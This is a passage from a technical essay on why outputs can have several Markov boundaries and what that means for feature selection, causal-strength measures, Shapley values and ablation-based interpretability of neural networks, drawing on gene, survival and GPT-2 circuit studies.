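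This argument assumes that the base algorithm finds a boundary in every reduced set of candidates as well as in the full set. Suppose a layer has two independent fair bits, A and C, and a third unit P that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The output equals P. Both {P} and {A, C} are then boundaries. Grow-shrink finds {P}, but after P is removed from the candidates it finds nothing, because neither A nor C alone is informative about the output. TIE* with grow-shrink as its base would therefore report {P} as the only boundary. With backward elimination as its base and accurate tests, it would find both.

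Statnikov and Aliferis tested TIE* on simulated data with 72 known boundaries, and it found all of them, both with 30 variables and with 1,000. A simpler method they tried, which deletes every member of each boundary before searching again, found only one. All 72 boundaries shared a variable, so deleting the first boundary made the others impossible to find. The same would happen in the four-activation network, where deleting both A and C leaves only B and D, which do not determine Y. KIAMB, which Wang and Wang later used as a base algorithm, found none of the 72 because it needs much larger samples.

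*TIED* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) describes a simulated dataset with many boundaries, so that others can test their methods in the same way. The task in a public challenge was to list those boundaries. An investigator could build a similar benchmark for activations by duplicating units in a small network whose wiring is known.

The correct gene sets are unknown in real data, so Statnikov and Aliferis checked whether the sets they found in one dataset also predicted well in another, from a different laboratory or measuring platform. The sets from TIE* predicted as well as the best method tested in five of six pairs of datasets, while each of the other methods did so in at most two. On average, TIE* did not overestimate how well its sets would predict in new data, whereas the other methods did. These results are evidence that many of the alternative gene sets were real and not accidents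 of a small sample.

### Instability is not the same as multiplicity

Some of the methods that Statnikov and Aliferis compared look for multiple good sets by searching random subsamples of the data. Different subsamples can lead to different sets because several sets are equally good, but also by chance. In their simulated gene data, larger samples reduced the number of equally good sets but still left more than a hundred. More data removes the differences due to chance, but it does not distinguish A from B in the four-activation network.

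The opposite mistake is to take stable results as evidence of a unique boundary. If A comes before B in the file, grow-shrink returns {A, C} on almost every large sample, but only because it always breaks the tie between A and B in the same way. Randomly reordering the activations before each search is a simple way to expose the problem.

The revised version of *Causal Inference in Degenerate Systems* (Wang and Wang, 2017) summarises how often nine algorithms found several boundaries in 13 benchmark datasets from many fields. The lowest count for any algorithm was six datasets, and five algorithms found several boundaries in all 13. There were only four datasets in which all nine found several. Multiple boundaries therefore seem to be common, but whether they are reported for a given dataset depends a good deal on the algorithm.

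The revised paper also helps to explain why the algorithms find so many boundaries. Wang and Wang prove that if there are many variables with many possible values, a joint distribution chosen at random is very likely to be close to one with several boundaries. A finite sample can't always distinguish this near failure of uniqueness from an exact one, even though exact failures may be rare.

### A faster search, and what counts as equally good

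TIE* restarts its base algorithm after every deletion and repeats many tests. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes TMFBS, an algorithm that avoids this repetition when the base algorithm is a forward search. An ordinary forward search adds the best candidate at each step. TMFBS also returns to earlier steps and tries the next-best candidates, leaving out those it has already explored, so it never builds the same set twice.

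On 11 datasets with 46 to 970 variables, TMFBS needed roughly half as many tests as TIE* and found almost exactly the same sets. Both algorithms found only one set in seven datasets, and 1 to 19 additional sets in the other four. With smaller samples, there were sometimes millions of sets, and the experimenters had to stop each search at 1,000. TMFBS was typically ten to a hundred times faster in these searches. Its guarantee depends on the same assumption about reduced sets of candidates, so it can also give wrong results on parity.

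Both algorithms need a rule for deciding when two sets are equally good, and comparing the sets' error rates can be misleading. In the four-activation network, {A} and {C} each leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y, so they predict it equally well, but neither is a blanket. Comparing a set with a true boundary avoids this problem if the performance measure is sensitive enough, but accuracy often isn't. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when a certain unit is on and 0.6 when it is off. The best guess is "yes" in both cases, so knowing the unit's value doesn't improve accuracy, even though it provides information about the answer.

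*Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* recommends two checks of whether two sets are equivalent. The first is a quick comparison of their performance, which eliminates most false matches. The second is a slower test of whether either set adds information once the other is known. In the paper's informal experiments, omitting such precautions often produced an extremely large number of sets that were not really equivalent.

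### When the list is too long

There can be too many boundaries for any algorithm to list in a reasonable time. Suppose an output depends on k independent activations, A₁ to A_k, none of which is redundant given the others, and each has an exact copy, B₁ to B_k. Every boundary contains exactly one activation from each pair, because it needs one to determine the output and a second would be redundant. Each pair gives two choices, so there are 2ᵏ boundaries. With 40 pairs there are about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that found a thousand per second would need about 35 years to list them.

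Statnikov and Aliferis acknowledge that the number of boundaries can grow exponentially, but TIE* finished within hours on real data with more than 10,000 gene probes. They suggest that biological pathways may be too sparse to produce the worst case. Nobody has shown that a wide layer in a neural network also avoids it.

An incomplete list of boundaries can be systematically misleading, although *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* recommends stopping the search early. A backtracking search changes its most recent choices first. With 40 copied pairs and a limit of 1,000 boundaries, it would vary only the last ten pairs, because these alone allow 1,024 combinations. The same member of each of the other 30 pairs would appear in every boundary on the list and would look essential when it isn't.

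Identifying the essential variables doesn't require listing every boundary. An investigator can run Algorithm 2 without stopping at the first success and record which members of M₀ can be replaced, and by what. For the 40 pairs, this takes 41 searches and finds all 80 activations. If an activation has several substitutes, the procedure may miss some, because each search returns only one set.

### Four ways to report the result

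Once an investigator knows that there are several boundaries, they still have to decide what to report. In the four-activation network, the main options are:

| Report | Result | What it supports | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection of all boundaries | C | In a complete layer, the output depends on every member | Omits A, and can be empty |
| Union of all boundaries | A, B and C | Every member is worth testing as a possible cause | Includes the proxy B |
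| Groups | C, and either A or B | In a complete layer, the output depends on at least one of A and B | Does not identify which one |
| Sample of boundaries | {B, C}, for example | Each set is sufficient for prediction | Can omit a cause, and frequency is not importance |

The intersection is the most cautious report. When the candidates are a complete layer of a plain network, it contains no proxies, for the reason given in the discussion of knockoffs. But it can omit nearly everything that matters. If the output equalled A, the boundaries would be {A} and {B} and their intersection would be empty, even though A alone controlled the output. So an empty intersection is not evidence that a behaviour is spread over many components.

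The union of the boundaries also includes variables that appear in some boundaries but not all, which Wang and Wang suggest reporting as "potential causes". This description is reasonable if recordings are the only evidence, because for any boundary, one could build a network that computes the output from only that boundary's members and produces exactly the same recordings. *Causal graph-based analysis of genome-wide association data in rheumatoid arthritis*, which applied TIE* to genetic variants, interprets the boundaries similarly. Under standard causal assumptions, each variant in them either belongs to the disease's local pathway or is statistically equivalent to variants that do.

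One can use outside knowledge to remove some of the proxies in a union. Wang and Wang point out that if the causal graph is partly known, then before searching one can exclude any variable that cannot be a direct cause. In a network, this means excluding units with no connection to the output, such as B. Most layers are densely connected, so this helps less in practice.

The union of all the boundaries can also omit an activation that the network uses. Suppose Y = A + ReLU(E − A), where A and E are bits and E is never 1 when A is 0. Then Y equals A on every input that occurs. If E is sometimes 0 when A is 1, {A} is the only boundary. But patching E to 1 while A is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

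Reporting groups preserves more of the structure. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* classifies variables as indispensable if they belong to every solution, replaceable if they belong to some, redundant if they are informative but belong to none, and irrelevant if they are never informative. Under this classification, C is indispensable, A and B are replaceable, D is irrelevant, and a noisy copy of A would be redundant. An older classification puts A, B and the noisy copy in the same category, because each adds no information once every other variable is known. Discarding that whole category would remove both A and B and lose half a bit of information.

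The same paper represents many solutions compactly as a graph in which every path from start to finish is one solution. For a dataset of CT images, 15 nodes represent 20 solutions, which have 212 variables in common. For 40 copied pairs, a chain of 40 nodes with two options each would be enough. However, the method builds the graph from a finished list of solutions, so it makes a long list easier to read but no easier to produce.

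A simple list of groups can be inaccurate. In the earlier example, three units compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. If predicting the output now requires knowing both x₁ and x₂, any two of the three units form a boundary. The third unit can replace either of the others, but not both at once. A report that the output requires "the first or the third, and the second or the third" would wrongly suggest that the third alone is enough. A graph of paths avoids this error because it shows which choices go together.

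When the list is too long, one can instead sample boundaries at random, for example by running backward elimination many times and deleting superfluous activations in a random order each time. With 40 copied pairs, each run keeps one member of each pair at random. Over twenty runs, both members of every pair would almost certainly be kept at least once, which would reveal all the replaceable activations.

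Activations that appear in more of the boundaries are not necessarily more important. Statnikov and Aliferis mention a rule of thumb that genes in a larger share of the sets may be closer to the pathway of interest, but warn that it does not hold for all distributions. In the example of ten linear units described earlier, the output depends only on the first unit, but any three of the other nine also determine it. The first unit appears in one of the 85 boundaries and each of the other nine appears in 28, so ranking the units by frequency would put the first unit last.

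### Small RNAs and survival

A recent medical study shows what is needed to interpret an intersection causally. In *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, Kraus, Ma and colleagues (2026) used blood samples from people aged 71 or over to look for causes of survival. They ran TIE* on 707 people and 1,015 variables, which included 828 small RNA molecules, age, and clinical measurements such as cholesterol particles and physical function.

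For two-year survival, each boundary had seven or eight members. The same four RNAs and one measure of physical function appeared in every boundary. Every boundary also included a count of HDL cholesterol particles, but some used the total count and others the count of small particles, so this shared member is a group of variables. There were 115 boundaries for five-year survival and ten for ten-year survival. Kraus and colleagues conclude that the variables common to all the two-year boundaries are expected to be direct causes of survival, provided there is no unmeasured confounding.

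The logic is sound if the assumptions hold, but the assumptions are harder to defend. Death cannot affect an earlier blood sample, so survival has no effects among the candidates. The direct causes of survival therefore form a blanket, which contains a boundary, and the intersection lies inside that boundary. This argument doesn't require a unique boundary or faithfulness.

Unmeasured confounding is the most obvious concern. An undiagnosed illness could change the RNA levels in a person's blood and also shorten their life. The RNAs would then be proxies for the illness, and could appear in every boundary because nothing else in the data measured it. In a separate group of 564 people, the RNAs predicted two-year survival with an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but five-year survival with an AUC of only 0.61. This drop would be expected if the RNAs partly reflected illness already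 under way, although a cause with short-lived effects could also produce it.

Measurement error can also add variables to a boundary. As noted earlier, the boundary included both A and its proxy B when recordings of the four-activation network were noisy. RNA sequencing is noisy too, so an RNA could appear in every boundary only because it helps correct for errors in measuring a true cause.

The intersection is also only as reliable as the list of boundaries. If TIE* misses a boundary, a replaceable variable may seem essential, and 707 people is a small sample for a search among 1,015 variables. Some evidence suggests that the selected sets were not exact boundaries. In cross-validation, a model with every variable predicted two-year survival slightly better than a model with seven variables chosen by a boundary search (an AUC of 0.92 against 0.90). The difference was statistically significant,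 but the two models also used different learning methods, and the difference was not significant in the separate group.

Kraus and colleagues also say that their procedure excludes no true cause that they measured. That requires the further assumption that the direct causes themselves form a boundary. If one cause is redundant given the others, as E is in the example above, every boundary may omit it.

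These assumptions matter because the study then estimates treatment effects. According to its fitted models, moving the RNAs identified as potential causes to favourable levels would raise estimated two-year survival in the separate group from 73% to 94%. Changing all the potential causes would raise it to 99.6%, in a group whose average age was 78. Nobody has carried out these interventions, and changing a proxy would not affect survival. Kraus and colleagues accept that their analysis does not replace experiments, and argue that its main benefit is to reduce the number needed.

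A similar interpretation is easier to justify for a network, because an investigator can record every unit in a layer without measurement error. This advantage disappears if the candidates are sparse autoencoder features and the investigator leaves out the reconstruction error. The omitted error can act as an unmeasured cause, and a feature may appear in every boundary only because it is correlated with that error.

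## What several boundaries do to measures of causal strength

A number for how strongly each component affects the output would help an investigator rank components or choose which one to edit, but a list of boundaries doesn't provide one. Wang and Wang proved in 2020 that when an output has several boundaries, no score computed from recorded data can meet four modest requirements for measuring causal strength.

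### The four requirements

Let X be a candidate and Y the output. The requirements for a measure of the direct effect of X on Y are:

- Identifiability: one can compute the strength from the joint distribution of Y and the candidates.
- Zero rule: if Y has a unique boundary and X is outside it, the strength is zero.
- Floor: if Y has a unique boundary M and X belongs to it, the strength is at least some positive amount that depends only on X, Y and the other members of M. (If the measure can be negative, this applies to its absolute value.)
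- Continuity: a small enough change in the joint distribution changes the strength only slightly.

The zero rule holds because a unique boundary already contains all the information the candidates have about Y. The floor is there because each member of the boundary adds information that the others lack. Wang and Wang suggest using that amount of information, I(X; Y | M \ {X}), as the floor. This quantity leaves out variables outside the boundary because they should not affect how strongly X acts on Y. Continuity matters for estimation because without it a small error in the estimated distribution can cause a large error in the strength.

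The theorem states that if X belongs to some but not all boundaries of Y, no measure meets all four requirements.

### The proof in the four-activation network

The proof adds a little noise in two places. In the four-activation network, A and B both copy the input bit u, and the output Y is 1 exactly when A and C are both 1. The first change makes B differ from u on a small share q of inputs and leaves everything else the same. {A, C} is then the only boundary. The joint distribution of A, C and Y has not changed, so A's strength is at least I(Y; A | C) = 0.5 bits, however small q is. As q shrinks to zero, the distribution approaches the original one, so by continuity A's strength in the original network is also at least 0.5 bits.

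Next, we move the noise from B to the recorded value of A, without changing the output. Now {B, C} is the only boundary and A is outside it, so by the zero rule A's strength is zero for every positive q. By continuity, it must also be zero in the original network, which contradicts the first result. The general proof uses the same argument for any two boundaries, one that contains X and one that does not.

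The second step describes exactly what would happen in a different network, whose output unit takes its input from B instead of A. It may look artificial for the original network, where noise inside A would normally reach the output. Without noise, the two networks produce identical recordings, so a score computed from the recordings must be the same for both. But A's strength should be at least 0.5 bits in the original network and zero in the other.

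The noise makes the boundary unique, but A's strength is still hard to estimate from a sample. When q is one in a thousand, {B, C} also passes as a boundary in 61% of samples of 1,000 inputs, and those samples look the same whichever of the two noisy networks produced them. Any method of estimating A's strength from 1,000 inputs will therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 bits in at least 30% of samples from one of the two networks.

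The floor is the most debatable of the four requirements. If it could shrink as B became a better copy of A, the proof would fail, and at least one familiar measure would satisfy the remaining requirements. Whether it should shrink depends on what the score is for. The score should fall as B improves if it is meant to measure how much information only A provides, but not if it is meant to measure how strongly A affects the output, because B is not an input to the output unit.

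### Three measures and how they fail

The familiar measure is conditional mutual information given all the other candidates. For variables with finitely many values, it is continuous, and when the boundary is unique, it is zero for variables outside the boundary and positive for those inside. But the positive scores have no fixed lower bound. With noise on B and q at 0.001, A's score is 0.0057 bits instead of the required 0.5. Without noise, A's score is zero, and multiplying the output by 100 would not change it.

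Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, proposed a measure called causal strength, which avoids this underestimate. They treat the arrow from X to Y as a wire, cut it, and feed the open end with random values from X's own distribution, independent of everything else. The causal strength is the resulting change in the joint distribution:

CS(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, l) · log₂ [ P(y | x, l) / Σₓ′ P(y | x′, l) · P(x′) ],

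where l stands for the values of the other direct causes of Y. In one of their examples, X is whether a person gets vaccinated and Y is whether they become infected. Cutting the arrow corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one.

If A and C are known to be the only direct causes of the output in the four-activation network, A's causal strength is 0.5 bits, averaged over the values of C. Cutting the wire from A changes nothing when C is 0, but when C is 1 it turns a certain output into a coin flip, a difference of one bit.

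If B might also be a direct cause, the formula requires the probability of each output when A and B disagree, which never happens in the recordings. The measure is then undefined, and any number for it depends on an assumption about the missing cases. Suppose the output is always 0 when C is 0:

| Assumed output when A and B disagree and C is 1 | Causal strength of A (bits) | Causal strength of B (bits) |
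|---|---|---|
| Equal to A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal to B | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 0.21 | 0.21 |

One could choose a row by convention, but the measure would then violate continuity. For every positive q, A's causal strength is 0.5 bits if the noise is on B and zero if it is on the recorded value of A, so no single value at q = 0 can be the limit of both. Wang and Wang prove the stronger result that distributions arbitrarily close to the original can produce any causal strength within an interval.

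The third measure, part mutual information, also tries to correct the underestimate, but it is symmetric in X and Y and doesn't require knowing the causal graph:

PMI(X; Y | L) = Σ P(x, y, l) · log₂ [ P(x, y | l) / (P\*(x | l) · P\*(y | l)) ],

where P\*(x | l) = Σ_y P(x | y, l) · P(y) and P\*(y | l) = Σₓ P(y | x, l) · P(x). The second of these averages contains the same missing probabilities as causal strength, so part mutual information is undefined in the same cases.

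Deterministic outputs cause another problem for part mutual information. The first average includes the probability of each value of A given that Y is 1 and C is 0, but the network never produces that combination, so part mutual information is undefined here. This is true even if B is not a candidate and the boundary is unique.

Wang and Wang note that any two of the zero rule, the floor and continuity are compatible. Conditional mutual information satisfies the zero rule and continuity. Causal strength and part mutual information, where defined, satisfy the zero rule and the floor. A measure that gives every variable the same large value satisfies the floor and continuity but is useless.

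### What recorded activations can settle

The theorem covers most scores that researchers compute by collecting activations and relating them to outputs. In the four-activation network, A and B have the same correlation with the output (0.58), and a probe that reads A and C predicts the output as well as one that reads B and C.

Scores from a fitted model don't distinguish A from B either. If a regression includes both, only the sum of their weights affects its predictions. For a given sum, a ridge penalty (the sum of the squared weights) is smallest when the two weights are equal. A lasso penalty (the sum of their absolute values) is the same for every split between two weights of the same sign, so if a lasso program selects A and drops B, that choice comes from the program rather than the data.

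Recordings can still narrow the answer down to a group, such as "A or B". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe such a group as an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish using the available interactions with a model. They compare it to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't find out which one by looking at them or weighing them, but we can by holding a magnet near them.

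Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often draw causal conclusions from associations. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. They also treat evidence from sparse autoencoders as associational when it shows only that the features reconstruct the activations well, or that a written description predicts when a feature is active.

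They also cite cases in which a linear probe is accurate but pushing activations along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. We would expect this if the probe had found a proxy, but it isn't proof, because a push can also fail by moving the activations outside their usual range.

### Splitting the credit

Some scores divide the credit between equivalent components. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. If we reveal the candidate components one at a time, we can measure how much information about Y each one adds. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders.

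In the four-activation network, A contributes 0.311 bits if it comes first and 0.5 bits if it comes after C but before B. If it comes after B, it contributes nothing. These cases cover a third, a sixth and a half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.311/3 + 0.5/6 = 0.187 bits. B has the same value, although the output does not depend on it. The scores also change if someone adds or removes copies that the output unit doesn't read:

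| Candidates | Score of A (bits) | Score of each unused copy (bits) | Score of C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.406 | – | 0.406 |
| A, C and one copy of A | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.437 |
| A, C and nine copies of A | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.483 |

With one copy of A, C appears more than twice as important as A, even though the network treats them identically. Adding up the scores of A and its copy doesn't fix this, because they total 0.374 bits, less than the 0.406 bits A had without the copy. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020) derive the same effect for any model with a duplicated input. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results depending on whether a sensitive attribute and its exact duplicate count as one feature or two.

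Shapley values violate the zero rule. If B is a slightly noisy copy of A, {A, C} is the only boundary, but B's score is still close to 0.187 bits. The values do satisfy continuity and, for a fixed number of candidates, the floor, though the guaranteed floor can be tiny. With 1,000 candidates, A is certain to contribute its 0.5 bits only when C comes first and A second, which happens in about one ordering in a million.

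A variable outside the boundary can score higher than the variables in it. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives an example with three independent causes of a target and a fourth variable equal to the sum of the causes plus noise. The three causes are the only boundary. Each cause scores 0.165 when measured by the share of variance explained, and the fourth variable scores 0.255 because it is the best single predictor. In another example from the paper, a variable outside the boundary scores about 0.22, more than the two members of the boundary combined (0.18).

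Kumar and colleagues describe a proposed variant that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that an exact copy made from another variable gets no credit. This would not distinguish A from B, since neither causes the other.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average with the minimum, so a feature scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one order. This removes B's undeserved credit, but it also removes A's credit, because each feature adds nothing after the other. Like conditional mutual information, the minimum loses the floor. They prove that the minimum identifies exactly the essential variables if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition that parity violates.

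They also extend the method to attention heads and sparse autoencoder features by switching units off and measuring the average output. These measurements don't depend only on recordings, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the condition can still fail. In the four-activation network, turning on either A or C has no effect while the other is off. The minimum is therefore zero for both, although the output depends on both.

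### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about direct effects, and a component can have a large indirect effect without a direct one. Suppose two earlier units, E and F, are independent fair bits, A is on exactly when at least one of them is on, and the output equals A. The candidates are A and E. The only boundary is {A}, so by the zero rule E's strength is zero. But switching E off would change the output whenever E is on and F is off, which is a quarter of inputs.

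Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing each causal measure with an easy-to-understand question that it answers. For E, one could ask how often the output would change if E were off. We cannot determine this from the strength of a direct arrow from E to the output.

Searching several layers at once makes the problem worse. If the candidates include two complete layers of a plain network and the output is not constant, each of those layers contains a boundary, so no activation belongs to every boundary. The theorem then applies to every activation that belongs to at least one boundary. This is another reason to search one layer at a time.

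The zero rule is also questionable for some direct effects. Janzing and colleagues consider two fair bits that are always equal, with an output that is their parity. The output is always 0, so its only boundary is empty and the zero rule assigns both bits a strength of zero. But cutting either arrow would make the output 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives each arrow a causal strength of one bit. Janzing and colleagues argue that the arrow matters because without it the output would not always be 0. Two units in a network whose contributions always cancel would be a similar case.

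Identifiability is the easiest requirement to give up for a network. Janzing and colleagues assume that we know how Y responds even to combinations of causes that never occur, and acknowledge that observational data cannot provide this. An engineer can find out by setting A to 1 and B to 0 and running the rest of the network. The first row of the causal strength table then applies, with 0.5 bits for A and zero for B. The theorem also doesn't cover weights and gradients, because they are properties of the network, not of the joint distribution.

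Even when the network is known, causal strength in bits can mislead about the size of an effect. Suppose the output were ReLU(0.99A + 0.01B + C − 1), which equals the original output on every input that occurs. Cutting the wire from B would change the output by at most 0.01, but the changed values would be distinct from the original ones, so B's causal strength would be 0.5 bits, the same as A's. Measuring the change in the output itself would show how small B's effect is.

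Shapley values can also be computed from the network instead of the recordings. One version holds some units at their actual values, draws the others independently of them, and averages the resulting outputs. B then always scores zero, because the output unit takes no input from it. But, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the score depends on combinations of values that never occurred in training. The model's response to them may have little to do with how it handles ordinary inputs.

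## Using interventions to tell a cause from a proxy

The impossibility theorem covers only scores computed from recordings, so it does not limit an engineer who can edit activations. What the engineer learns from an edit depends on why the output has several Markov boundaries.

### Three networks with the same recordings

Keep the activations of the four-activation network (A = u, B = u, C = v and D = w) and compare three ways of computing the output:

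- Proxy network: Y = ReLU(A + C − 1)
- Either-or network: Y = ReLU(max(A, B) + C − 1)
- Averaging network: Y = ReLU((A + B)/2 + C − 1)

The proxy network is the original one, which ignores B. The either-or network outputs 1 when C and at least one of A and B are on. The averaging network splits the weight equally between A and B. Because A and B agree on every input, all three networks produce identical recordings and have the same two boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}.

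The networks respond differently to edits. On the input u = v = 1, where the unedited output is 1, zeroing activations gives these outputs:

| Edit | Proxy network | Either-or network | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So an output can have several boundaries for two different reasons. Some activations may be proxies, like B in the proxy network, and a single edit can show this. Or the network itself may be redundant. In the either-or network, an engineer who ablated A and B one at a time would find no effect for either and might discard both, although the output depends on the pair.

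The result also depends on how finely the engineer measures the output. Suppose the averaging network answers "yes" when Y exceeds 0.4. Zeroing A or B alone then leaves the answer unchanged, as in the either-or network. If the cutoff is 0.6, zeroing either one changes the answer. Recording Y itself avoids this ambiguity.

### Causes that single ablations miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so by this test neither rock is a cause. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

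Preemption differs slightly from overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Once the first cause is known, ablating it can reveal the preempted cause that takes over. For overdetermination, Mueller notes, it isn't clear which sets of components to remove together.

The either-or network could be a case of either, depending on its wiring. For bits, there are two ways to compute max(A, B) with a ReLU unit:

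- A + ReLU(B − A). The ReLU unit is zero on every input that occurs, and becomes active only if an edit makes A smaller than B. This is preemption, since B normally does nothing.
- 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). When u is 1, A and B both hold the ReLU unit at zero, and either would be enough. This is overdetermination.

Setting A and B to 0 or 1 in any combination gives the same outputs in both versions. To tell the versions apart, the engineer has to look at the ReLU unit as well as the output.

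Mueller's main practical suggestion is to ablate a component where it is active and also to switch it on where it is inactive. In the either-or network, with input u = 0 and v = 1, switching on A alone raises the output from 0 to 1, which reveals a cause that ablation missed.

Another difficulty is that a backward search through the layers, like NeuCEPT's, may collect units that affect a member of a later layer's boundary without affecting the output. Mueller borrows a similar case from the philosophical literature, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

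Mueller argues for keeping some of them because they explain how later components arise. An earlier study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists found a feature for "the next item" that seemed to have no inputs. When Mueller treated that feature's activation as the output to explain, the search found earlier features that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

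The best-known evidence of redundancy in language models comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Attention heads that they called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential of these backup name movers, and guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off.

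*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

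The second response doesn't involve a substitute. Suppose A adds 1 to a score and a later unit subtracts 0.7 · A. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over A's role. So a small ablation effect doesn't establish redundancy.

Later research has concentrated on finding and explaining backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ablating each of the other heads in GPT-2 small twice, once with the three name movers in place and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best of the standard scores they computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups.

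They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone. A search for Markov boundaries can't detect such a backup either, because the search uses only the activations and the output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether backups "switch on". In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that most apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the intervention. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly.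 Of 81 later components, 52 reliably worked against these neurons and 16 with them.

They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, but this goes further than their evidence, which comes from one task in four models and from seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both responses in one model, Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve earlier text were removed one by one, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying lost nearly all of their effect.

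### Why ranking components one at a time fails

Most circuit searches score each component separately and keep the highest. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain what these scores leave out. They compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one and patch in two directions:

- Noising runs the clean prompt with one component's value taken from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much the output falls.
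- Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with one component's value taken from the clean prompt, and measures how much the output rises.

The two results differ by an interaction term, which captures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

Take u = v = 1 as the clean input and u = 0, v = 1 as the corrupted one. The effects of A are then:

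| Network | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either-or | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The negative interaction in the either-or network reflects its redundancy, since A matters only when B is missing. But the measured effects depend on the choice of corrupted input. If v also changes to 0, both effects of A are zero. Removing A from the clean run has no effect because B is still present, and neither does restoring A in the corrupted run, where C is missing. Testing a component in both directions can therefore still miss a cause.

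Vaidvanathan and colleagues found large interactions in the GPT-2 circuit, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring the name mover L9H9 to a corrupted run (denoising) raised the preference for the correct name by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Removing it from a clean run (noising) lowered the preference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. Four of the backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

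Ranking by denoising instead creates the opposite problem. Nine heads in the circuit help detect repeated names. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so these heads have nothing to detect when restored alone.

Individual scores also do not predict the effect of removing several components together. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit strengthen this preference when the circuit is intact but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. Accounting for every interaction among the 26 heads would require a term for each group of two or more, about 67 million in total.

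A negative interaction is a reason to look for a substitute, but it doesn't identify one. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. Another backup head, L10H2, had a very small interaction, and only joint ablation revealed that its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers.

How much a ranking degrades depends on the prompts and the model. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. For the name task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interactions in 99 of 129 artificial networks that researchers use to test circuit searches, so a method can do well on these tests without being able to handle redundancy.

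### Edits create states the network never meets

Any edit that separates A from B creates a combination of values that no input produces. The activations whose role is in doubt are those that belong to some boundaries but not all. By Wang and Wang's lemma, each of them has at least one value that would create such a combination if patched into the wrong input.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a geometric version of this. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc. Combining the first value from the disc's rightmost point with the second value from its topmost point gives a point outside the disc. The paper shows that patching single coordinates is sure to stay within the natural values only if those values fill a box aligned with the axes. Every combination occurs in such a box, which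 also guarantees a unique boundary.

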